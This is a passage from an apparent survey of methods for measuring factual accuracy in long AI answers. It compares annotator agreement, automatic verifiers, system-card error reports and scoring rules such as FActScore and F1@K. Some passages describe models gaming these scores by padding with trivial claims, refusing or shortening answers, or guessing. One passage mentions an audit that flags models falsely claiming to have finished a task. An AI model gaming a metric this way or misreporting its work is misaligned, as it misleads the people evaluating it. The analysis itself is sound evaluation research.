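
### SAFE and the disputed labels

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the human annotators. Their method, SAFE, splits a response into claims, removes the irrelevant ones, and checks the rest using Google Search. They ran it on about 16,000 facts from Min and colleagues' study, and its labels matched the human ones for 72 percent of them.

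Wei and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements using the whole web and judged SAFE to be right in 76 of them. SAFE and the human labels disagreed on 28 percent of all the facts, so if those 100 cases were typical, the human labels were wrong for about 21 percent of all the facts. They also found SAFE more than 20 times cheaper than human annotation.

But the freelancers were using Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the whole web. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, a freelancer who followed the instructions would have marked it as not supported, and the researchers would have counted that as an error. Amatya and colleagues found that the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so the difference in sources could explain many of the disputes. SAFE may still have been more accurate than the freelancers,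 but we can't tell by how much from this comparison.

### Specialists who missed planted errors

Huang and colleagues tested specialists on much harder material. They recruited researchers in fields such as public health and control theory who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Each specialist proposed six research questions, and AI systems wrote a long report on each question. The specialists chose the three reports they felt most confident about and checked 40 claims from each report, labelling each claim supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

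A quarter of the items were hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers made four fifths of these by altering sentences from the reports to make them wrong, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The rest were accurate sentences with narrow, clearly cited claims. The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full.

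The specialists labelled only 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Four in five claims were altered sentences, so if any label other than "supported" counted as a rejection, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80 percent. The specialists must have missed between 24 and 49 percent of the altered sentences, depending on how many accurate ones they wrongly rejected.

Huang and colleagues tested whole sentences rather than atomic claims to avoid errors from splitting. A single faulty part made the whole sentence wrong, so a specialist could confirm most of a sentence and still misjudge it by overlooking a missing qualification. Splitting might have made the omission easier to notice. They also designed the alterations to resemble realistic mistakes, so the result doesn't show how often specialists misjudge ordinary claims.

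In four later rounds, AI agents challenged labels they disagreed with and gave their evidence. The specialists compared each challenge with the existing explanation and decided which was stronger. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 90.9 percent. This may be because people find it easier to judge two explanations than to search for evidence themselves, but the agents also improved from round to round, which may account for part of the gain. If an agent and a specialist make the same mistake, the agent won't challenge the label.

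An evaluator can use this procedure by having people review the claims where two verifiers disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. Reviewers should see the original passages as well as the explanations, because Si and colleagues found that a model's explanation can make people confident in a wrong verdict.

### Fact-checkers and political news

Wilde and colleagues had specialists with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims from AI answers about political news. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). They agreed much more about the type of source an answer cited, such as scholarly or journalistic, with an alpha of 0.83.

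Most disagreements about claims concerned how strictly to apply the standard, not the facts. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they are enough to support "most states". Checking whether a source is a newspaper usually requires much less interpretation.

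Clearer guidelines can help. Agreement about source types rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on the practice set after the researchers revised their instructions. Guidelines for checking claims could specify how many states count as "most" or how far a rounded number can be from the exact one. The splitter could also flag vague words so verifiers don't have to invent a threshold.

Senior experts settled the disagreements to produce gold labels, but some of these were still questionable. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI verifier had marked false. The verifier was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60 percent of them. For example, the experts had marked as true an answer's claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

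### Why raw agreement and alpha are not comparable

An alpha of 0.39 can't be compared directly with FActScore's raw agreement of about 90 percent, because alpha leaves out matches expected by chance. Rearranging the formula for alpha makes it possible to estimate the raw agreement behind Wilde and colleagues' result:

observed disagreement = (1 − alpha) × disagreement expected by chance

About 20 percent of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If each expert marked 20 percent of the claims as false, two experts would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of them. The observed disagreement would then be 0.61 × 32 percent, or about 20 percent, which means raw agreement of about 80 percent.

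The table compares this with the other studies. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the published results.

| Study | Labels | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, InstructGPT | 3 | 96% | about 0.93 |
| Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI | 3 | 88% | about 0.73 |
| Wilde and colleagues | 2 | about 80% | 0.39 |
| Amatya and colleagues | 2 | 78% | 0.50 |
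| Jung and colleagues | 3 | 69% | 0.52 |

The news experts in Wilde and colleagues' study probably agreed with each other more often than the two doctors in Jung and colleagues' study, but the experts' agreement was lower after correcting for chance. The doctors chose among three labels and used them more evenly, so they would have agreed by chance on about 36 percent of the facts, compared with 68 percent for the news experts.

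Alpha was low partly because few of the news claims were false. If half had been false and the experts had still agreed on 80 percent of all the claims, alpha would have been about 0.6. Evaluators should publish the raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the number of claims with each label.

The studies used different claims, sources and rules, so even on the same scale, their results don't show that one group of people was more careful than another. Agreement was highest for biographies checked against Wikipedia and lower for medicine and politics, where verifiers have to interpret more.

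### The accuracy of automatic verifiers

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore using 300 claims, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. Others were only song titles that the splitter had taken from a list.

When both annotators agreed on a label, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. It therefore tends to underestimate how many claims the evidence supports. The annotators could use only the search results supplied to them, so the audit tested how well VeriScore judged claims against those results, not whether the search had found the right pages or whether those pages were correct.

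Lage and Ostermann used four open models to check the facts from Min and colleagues' human study. The table shows the factual precision of each set of biographies according to each model.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
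| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

All the verifiers ranked the three models in the same order, but their scores differed by up to 30 points. Qwen's score almost exactly matched the human score for InstructGPT but was 19 points too low for PerplexityAI. An evaluator who had tested Qwen only on InstructGPT's biographies would have trusted it too much. A matching total can also hide errors, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. A test of a verifier should therefore compare its individual verdicts with human ones, on text from each model being evaluated.

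In the health study, Jung and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts with those of two doctors. The model agreed with the doctors on about 70 percent of the facts, almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the model can replace one of the doctors, but not that it is right 70 percent of the time, since the doctors often disagreed. Jung and colleagues therefore had a third doctor settle the disagreements and tested the model against the resulting labels too. Once evaluators have measured a verifier's error rates this way, they can use a statistical correction to adjust the scores.

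### Time and cost per claim

Checking a claim can take seconds or hours. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, so the $4 they spent on each biography paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or 14 to 37 seconds per fact. Checkers can work this quickly when they can check many of the facts against one Wikipedia page, but the speed may also have caused some errors in their labels.

The doctors in Jung and colleagues' study took an average of six minutes to check each fact, even though they already had the relevant review. At that rate, one doctor would need 3.5 hours to check an answer with 35 facts, and 350 hours to check 100 such answers. Huang and colleagues report that checking a single claim in a research report can take hours, and that one report may contain hundreds of claims.

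Having people check every claim at this pace is impractical for most evaluators. They can instead run an automatic verifier on all the claims and have people check a sample. The sample should include enough accepted and rejected claims to measure both kinds of error. If a verifier rejects only 5 percent of claims, a random sample of 100 would contain about five rejections, too few to estimate how often rejections are wrong.

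### How AI companies report factual errors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports how often the new model's responses contain any error and how often they repeat the flagged one. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially likely to produce errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

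A longer response has more chances to contain an error, even if each claim is equally reliable. In Wilde and colleagues' tests, only 0.85 percent of GPT-5.5's claims were false, but 8.9 percent of its responses contained at least one false claim. The average response had about 14 claims.

According to the online magazine Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 also listed claim-level results, with errors in 0.8 percent of claims and 5.8 percent of responses, as checked by a model with web access. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than the previous model on medical, legal and financial questions, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. This relative figure doesn't give the actual error rate, which could have fallen from 20 percent to 9.5 percent or from 2 percent to 0.95 percent.

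Small differences between published rates may not mean much. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Astra's hallucination rate in the launch announcement changed from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and the test run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised the system card for leaving out even the number of test items. A rate of 4.2 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points with 500 independent items and 0.6 points with 5,000.

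Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without searching. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the score rises with correct answers and falls with incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor, within the margin of error. It abstained less often, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

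The card also includes an automated audit that scores simulated conversations for problems such as misrepresenting a file or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The scores go up to 10, so the audit is closer to a Likert rating than to a claim check. Anthropic's factual accuracy results can't be compared with OpenAI's error rates, because Anthropic's come from questions answered from memory and OpenAI's come from conversations in which an earlier model had already made a mistake.

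## How to turn checked claims into a score

After a verifier has labelled each claim, most evaluators start by calculating factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports. A model can raise its precision by saying less, stating the obvious or declining to answer, so evaluators often also measure how much the text covers. They also have to decide how to treat irrelevant claims and whether some claims matter more than others.

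### Factual precision

If a text contains N claims and the source supports S of them:

precision = S / N

The bridge answer has a precision of 6/8, or 0.75. Min and colleagues calculate this precision for each text and average the results to get a model's FActScore. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself.

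The first and third assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but less well for political news or the open web. The second is doubtful for almost any text, because readers care more about some facts than others.

Weighting every claim equally also makes the score depend on how the splitter divides the answer, so the coarser split of the bridge answer has a precision of only 3/5, or 0.60.

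The score also depends on how an evaluator averages over texts. Suppose a second answer makes a single claim, which is correct. The mean of the two precisions is 0.875, but pooling the claims gives 7/9, or 0.78. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the original model's biographies contained an average of 27.6 claims, of which web search supported 12.0. That is 43 percent of all the claims, but the average precision per biography was 35 percent, because biographies with more claims tended to have higher precision and biographies with no claims counted as zero.

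### Short answers and refusals

Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate for all three models they studied, so cutting a biography short would usually raise its precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to maximise precision made its answers much shorter and less detailed.

High precision can be misleading. FAITH, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, had the highest average precision on biographies, 37 percent, but its biographies were about one sentence long and contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

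A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is undefined. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, which favors models that decline difficult requests. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2 percent of the biographies and scored 58.3 percent on the rest. If refusals counted as zero, its score would be 50.0 percent, and its lead over InstructGPT, which almost never refused, would shrink from 16 points to 8.

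The same effect occurs with short questions. Amatya and colleagues gave 1,000 of them to their original model, which attempted 188 and got 34 right. After training with a method called FLAME, it attempted 149 and got 32 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1 to 21.5 percent, even though it gave fewer correct answers.

Counting refusals as zero treats "I don't know" as no better than an answer in which every claim is false, yet a hospital would much rather have a chatbot decline a question than invent a dose. Evaluators should report the refusal rate separately and say how they scored texts with no claims. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10 percent when such texts counted as zero and 78 percent when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

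### Adding recall with F1@K

Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, introduced a score called F1@K that also rewards coverage. K is the number of supported claims that counts as full coverage:

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is zero if the source supports no claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. The table shows F1 for several versions of the bridge answer, with K set to 10.

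| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Original answer, coarser split | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| One correct claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Original answer plus four trivial truths | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

The one-claim answer now scores far below the original. The coarser split also scores much lower, because larger units make it harder to reach ten supported ones. An evaluator therefore needs to set K using the same splitter that will be applied to the texts being tested.

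When a text has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies:

F1@K = 2S / (N + K)

F1@K can reward guessing. Suppose the model adds a ninth claim to the bridge answer with a 50 percent chance of being right. Its expected precision falls from 0.75 to 0.72, but its expected F1@10 rises from 0.67 to 0.68. While the number of correct claims is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current F1@K. In this example, that threshold is one in three. F1@K is therefore a poor choice where a false claim could do serious harm.

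### Choosing K

The choice of K is not standardized. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models make in each type of text. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) also uses the median number of claims, but *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. If the bridge answer were typical, K would be 8 under the first rule, and the answer's F1@K would be 0.75. Under the second rule, K would be 6 and the F1@K would be 0.86.

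Both rules make a model's score depend on the other models in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models changed the F1@K of identical responses by more than 0.1, so they fixed K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general instructions. A fixed K makes scores comparable, but the scores don't measure whether a text contains the right information.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the behaviour of models cannot determine how many facts a good answer needs, because that depends on the question and the level of detail the user wants. They instead retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of reference facts, and measure the share that the answer covers. The local history about the bridge could yield ten reference facts:

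- The bridge carries the coast road.
- It crosses the River Senn.
- It is a steel arch bridge.
- Clara Venn designed it.
- It opened in May 1934.
- Construction took three years.
- It is 310 metres long.
- It has two lanes.
- It has a footpath.
- The footpath is on the seaward side.

The bridge answer covers six of the ten, so its recall is 0.60. This happens to match its recall with K at 10, but the list also shows that the answer leaves out the coast road, the correct opening date, the construction time and the side the footpath is on.

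Jafari and colleagues found that longer answers did not necessarily cover many more of the reference facts. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8.1 claims per reference fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher (44.4 percent against 42.6), and its precision was ten points lower.

The scores depend heavily on the retrieved documents. Precision on biographies was between 6 and 14 percent for all six models, partly because the method checks claims against documents retrieved for the question instead of searching for each claim separately. If a reference answer exists, evaluators can skip retrieval. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues describe a measure in the RAGAS software that splits both the answer and the reference into claims and compares them in both directions.

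### Padding with trivial claims

The four trivial truths in the F1@10 table could be that the Ostrey Bridge exists, that it is a bridge, that the River Senn is a river and that Clara Venn is a person. Adding them raises precision from 0.75 to 0.83 without correcting either unsupported claim. It raises F1@10 more, from 0.67 to 0.91, so including recall in the score increases the reward for padding.

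In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to pad biographies. They wrote a few examples that stated the obvious or repeated easy facts, had Mistral 7B generate more in the same style, and trained Mistral and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the results. They then used FActScore to score the biographies with and without a filter called Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
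|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, stating the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeating easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, stating the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's padded biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false and then added padding. These biographies could score higher than the accurate originals.

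Core selects claims before the verifier checks them. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

The obvious facts are statements that apply to any subject of that kind, such as that a person exists. If they make a claim almost certain, its weight is close to zero. Core then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, under two main conditions. No chosen claim may imply another, and the claims must follow from the original text, with some allowance for errors. On the bridge answer, Core should discard all four trivial truths and return the precision to 0.75.

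The filter lowered the scores of ordinary biographies only slightly, but it lowered the score of ordinary medical answers from 83.4 to 71.3 percent. Part of that drop may be a fair penalty for obvious statements, and part may come from mistakes by the models that estimate surprise and implication. An evaluator using Core should read a sample of the claims it discards.

### Irrelevant claims

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained little about Wildes.

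An evaluator can score irrelevant claims in three ways. Suppose the bridge answer also contained two supported claims about fishing in the River Senn. Giving them full credit raises the answer's precision to 8/10, or 0.80. Giving them no credit but keeping them in the total lowers it to 6/10, or 0.60. Removing them leaves it at 6/8, or 0.75.

Min and colleagues count irrelevant claims in the total but give them no credit. This matters most for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Removing irrelevant claims from the total would raise its score from 71.5 to about 85 percent, and ChatGPT's from 58.3 to about 65 percent. But many of the irrelevant claims depended on an earlier false one, so removing them would also hide some of the consequences of errors.

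VeriScore gives full credit to irrelevant claims if the evidence supports them. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to identify such claims and removed the credit. For models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. The filter also changed the ranking on general instructions. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' method had the highest precision before filtering, at 62.4 percent. After filtering, its precision was 47.1 percent, tied for the lowest among the models that wrote long answers.

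The true effect is probably smaller. In a human audit, the filter was right about 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. If the 55 percent rate held for both tasks, the drops would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general instructions.

Chen and colleagues tried to discourage irrelevant answers by adding two terms to the precision reward, one for the number of supported claims and one for whether a language model preferred the answer to the original model's. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward still increased with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. However, their version of the trained model included such claims in 36 percent of its biographies, no more often than the other models that wrote long answers. They also ran only a tenth of the original training, so their results do not show that the full method encourages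 irrelevant claims.

### Weighting claims by importance

An evaluator can give each claim a weight, w, and divide the weight of the supported claims by the total:

weighted precision = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the source supports claim i and 0 if it doesn't. If the opening year had a weight of 3 and every other claim in the bridge answer had a weight of 1, weighted precision would be 6/10, or 0.60. If the user had asked only when the bridge opened, the evaluator could count just that claim, and the score would be zero.

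In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores detect serious errors better. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then remove or falsify the most important fact in each answer. A language model labelled each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important, without considering whether the claim was true. The model also extracted vital facts from source documents to check for omissions. The table shows the results for questions with a single answer, such as who wrote a book.

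| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital reference fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the key fact was wrong and hardly changed when it was missing. Precision of vital claims fell much more when the fact was wrong, but it was no better at detecting omissions, because a claim that isn't in the text can't lower precision. Comparing answers with vital reference facts detected more omissions but also flagged over half of the original answers, so it is more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a single answer is complete.

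Vital facts are harder to identify when a question is open-ended. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace in a biography. They leave open where numerical weights should come from. Evaluators who choose their own weights should set them before seeing the results and check whether other reasonable weights change the ranking.

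People can label importance more consistently when there is a specific question. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Annotators labelled a claim "main" if it directly answered the question, "sub" if it gave related information, and "irrelevant" otherwise. If the question were whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the false claim that there is normally a fee would be "main". When two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, all the importance labels matched on 96 percent of them.

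Only 25 percent of the claims were main claims, so an unweighted score mostly measures supporting detail. Among claims that could be evaluated, evidence supported 54.3 percent of main claims and 54.7 percent of sub claims, so weighting would barely have changed the overall precision on this dataset. It could still change the scores of individual answers considerably.

Weighting can also magnify a verifier's mistakes. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate at checking main claims than sub claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6 percent, but it scored 67.0 percent on main claims, below GPT-5.1's 70.7 percent. An evaluator who gives main claims more weight should therefore test the verifier on those claims separately.

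### True claims in a misleading text

A text can be misleading even if every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure with the same name. The biography therefore described a man who never existed, but it had a FActScore of 100 percent because Wikipedia supports each date for someone called Dick Hanley.

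Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group, and checks the group against that page. Human annotators used both methods on 100 biographies from each of three models. With D-FActScore, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 94.8 to 78.4 percent and Tulu 2 13B's from 91.9 to 83.2 percent, which reversed their order. ChatGPT's fell only from 98.3 to 92.1 percent, because it usually made clear when it was describing different people. Chiang and Lee chose names that several people share, so these gaps would be smaller for most biographies.

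The connection between two facts can also be false. Suppose an answer said that the Ostrey Bridge opened in May 1934 and that its three years of construction then began. The local history supports the date and the length of construction, but construction came before the opening. Chiang and Lee give an example of a false cause: Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one does not explain the other. D-FActScore doesn't address this problem.

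A splitter can help by turning the connection into a separate claim, such as "construction of the Ostrey Bridge began after it opened". Niwa and colleagues instruct the model to restore missing relations of time, cause and comparison. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) instead represents a claim as a network of people, things and relations, so that the verifier has information about how the parts connect. Some statements can't be split at all. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, which loses its meaning if the event is separated from its effect. Even when a splitter captures a false connection, that connection may be only one claim among dozens and have little effect on the score.

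Omissions can mislead readers too. Suppose the Ostrey Bridge closed to traffic last year, and a driver asks for a description of it before planning a route. An answer that correctly gave the bridge's designer, length and opening date but didn't mention the closure would have 100 percent precision. Measuring recall against a list of reference facts would reveal the omission only if the list included the closure. If the evaluator took the list from a local history written before the bridge closed, it wouldn't.

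## What happens when the same texts are both rated and checked

Claim checks usually differ from Likert ratings in the number of answer categories, the amount of text judged at once and the use of evidence. Several studies have applied both methods to the same texts, and some held one or two of these factors constant. Checks usually produced closer agreement about factual errors, but much of the improvement came from averaging many small judgements. Whole-text ratings worked better for relevance, while results for completeness depended on whether the judge split the answer or the reference into claims.

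### Long summaries, whole and by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 120 summaries averaging a little over 200 words. Some summarised science fiction stories and others biomedical articles. Three people rated the faithfulness of each whole summary, and three people marked whether the source supported each clause. The table shows the average spread (standard deviation) between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

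| Summaries | Whole-text ratings | Clause checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order for the stories, and they also matched for the biomedical summaries with limits on copying. Each set had only three systems, counting the human writers, so this is weak evidence of whether the methods would agree on systems of similar quality.

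Both groups of annotators had the source document, so access to evidence doesn't explain the difference in spread. The clause checkers also saw automatic highlights of relevant passages, but in a separate test the highlights barely affected accuracy.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of unit size, because the scale changed too. Raters scored the stories from 1 to 100 and the biomedical summaries on five points, while clause checkers answered yes or no. But the number of categories probably explains little of the gain. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or yes-or-no ones, and Tang and colleagues found ten-point ratings slightly more reliable than five-point ones.

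The two methods also used different annotators. The story raters had helped to create the dataset, whereas the clause checkers had passed a test on finding planted errors. That screening may have made the checkers more consistent regardless of the method.

### How averaging reduces the spread

The mean of many marks varies less than a single mark, even if the annotators are no better at judging. Let s be the spread of one mark between annotators, n the number of clauses, and ρ the correlation between one annotator's errors on different clauses. Then:

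spread of the mean = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the spread falls in proportion to 1/√n. If a harsh annotator tends to reject everything, ρ is above zero, and adding clauses can't remove the part of the spread caused by that harshness.

The published agreement figures allow a rough test of how much averaging contributed. All three checkers agreed on 82 percent of the story clauses. In the other 18 percent, one checker differed from the other two, so a pair of checkers disagreed on about 12 percent of clauses on average. For yes-or-no marks, s is the square root of half the disagreement rate, or about 24.5 points out of 100, which is larger than the 18.5 points between whole-text ratings.

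Krishna and colleagues estimate that a 24-word summary has two or three clauses, so their summaries probably had about 20 each. Averaging 20 independent marks would reduce the spread from 24.5 points to 5.5, close to the 6.8 they found. The same calculation for the biomedical summaries gives 6.6 points, compared with 7.3 and 9.3 in the table. Averaging is enough to explain the smaller spread, even if people judge a clause no more consistently than a whole summary.

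Another result fits this explanation. When the researchers used only a random half of the clauses, the spread rose by 30 to 40 percent, compared with the 41 percent the formula gives for independent errors. Scores from half the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, although some correlation was inevitable because the full scores included the same marks.

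Averaging also works for ratings. An evaluator would need the mean of about seven whole-text ratings to match one person's clause checks on the stories, but only two for the biomedical summaries with limits on copying. Clause checks also take time. In the test of highlights, people without highlights took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for 20 clauses. In fields where experts often disagree about single claims, such as medicine and politics, s is larger, so the evaluator needs more claims to get the same spread.

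A smaller spread alone does not show higher reliability, because reliability also depends on how much the texts differ. If every rater gave every summary 80, the spread would be zero, but the scores would not distinguish one summary from another. The clause checks do seem to have been more informative than that. On the biomedical summaries, confidence intervals for correlations with automatic measures were about 0.15 wide with clause checks, compared with 0.35 with ratings.

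Higher reliability also doesn't prove higher validity. If the local history misprints the Ostrey Bridge's opening year, three careful checkers will all give the same wrong verdict, and averaging their verdicts won't reveal the error. The clause checkers labeled 93 percent of clauses correctly in a test where half contained a planted error, such as a swapped name or an added "not". But that test didn't include whole-text ratings, so it can't show which method is more valid.

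### High agreement with many missed errors

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) shows that annotators can agree strongly on labels that have low validity. Three freelancers marked every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories as faithful or unfaithful. Their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.85).

The researchers then collected yes-or-no verdicts on whole summaries in two ways. Three of the researchers judged the summaries and discussed their disagreements. Three new freelancers judged the summaries after reading GPT-4's suggestions of possible errors. Agreement was low in both groups, with a kappa of 0.27 among the researchers before discussion and 0.23 among the freelancers.

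After merging the results and discarding false alarms from the GPT-4 group, the researchers counted 60 unfaithful summaries. The sentence markers had found 35 of them, the researchers 43 and the GPT-4 group 50, though the GPT-4 group had also wrongly rejected 15 faithful summaries. The sentence markers had missed the most even though their agreement was the highest. Many of the missed errors were small. In one story, a man rejects the main character and his husband then insults her, but the summary attributes both actions to the same man.

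The other two groups also had discussion or suggestions to help them, so this doesn't show that whole-text verdicts find more errors in general. In an earlier trial, which is a closer comparison, freelancers from the same website judged whole summaries without help and voted 64 percent of them faithful. The figure from the sentence marks was almost the same, at 63.5 percent.

The choice of annotators made a much larger difference. In that trial, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 97 percent of the summaries faithful, while the researchers judged 45 percent faithful. In a test by Krishna and colleagues where guessing would score 50 percent, Mechanical Turk workers judged 62 percent of clauses correctly and freelancers 90 percent.

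### The same doctors using the same scale

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to changing only the size of the unit being rated. The researchers collected answers from doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to 100 patients' questions. Three other doctors rated each answer as a whole and also rated up to six of its sentences separately, with the rest of the answer in view. Both kinds of rating used the same five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to three categories before calculating agreement.

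| Property | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Smaller units seem to have improved agreement about correctness and reduced agreement about relevance. A sentence of background may look irrelevant on its own but help answer the question. For risks, the gain almost vanished when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, which gave an agreement of 0.27. To judge whether an answer communicates the risks, a doctor has to notice missing warnings, which no single sentence shows.

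The gain in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks. The figures are Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of categories alone. If doctors marked 97 percent of sentences as correct at random, they would agree about 94 percent of the time and have a Randolph's kappa of 0.91. Average correctness in the sentence ratings was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so the high agreement may mostly reflect how few errors anyone saw.

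The two methods also produced different rankings of the doctors and models. In the whole-answer ratings, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, behind GPT-4 at 0.92 and Llama at 0.93. In the sentence ratings, the doctors came first with 0.99, followed by GPT-4 with 0.98 and Llama with 0.93.

The doctors wrote the shortest answers, so Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and detail for correctness. The raters may instead have penalised short answers for omissions, which ratings of individual sentences can't detect. The study defined correctness as agreement with current medical knowledge, so under either explanation the whole-answer ratings measured more than correctness.

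Rating a whole answer took an average of 239 seconds, compared with 460 for rating individual sentences. Rating three sentences per answer instead of six took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the scores still correlated above 0.8 with the six-sentence scores.

### Content units and prior preferences

Liu and colleagues' study of atomic content units compared them with three kinds of rating. Crowd workers from one pool evaluated summaries that 12 systems wrote of 100 news articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it without seeing the article, how well it covered the article's important points, and how similar its content was to a reference summary. They also marked which facts from the reference appeared in it.

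A longer summary has more room for these facts, so the researchers reduced the scores of summaries longer than the reference:

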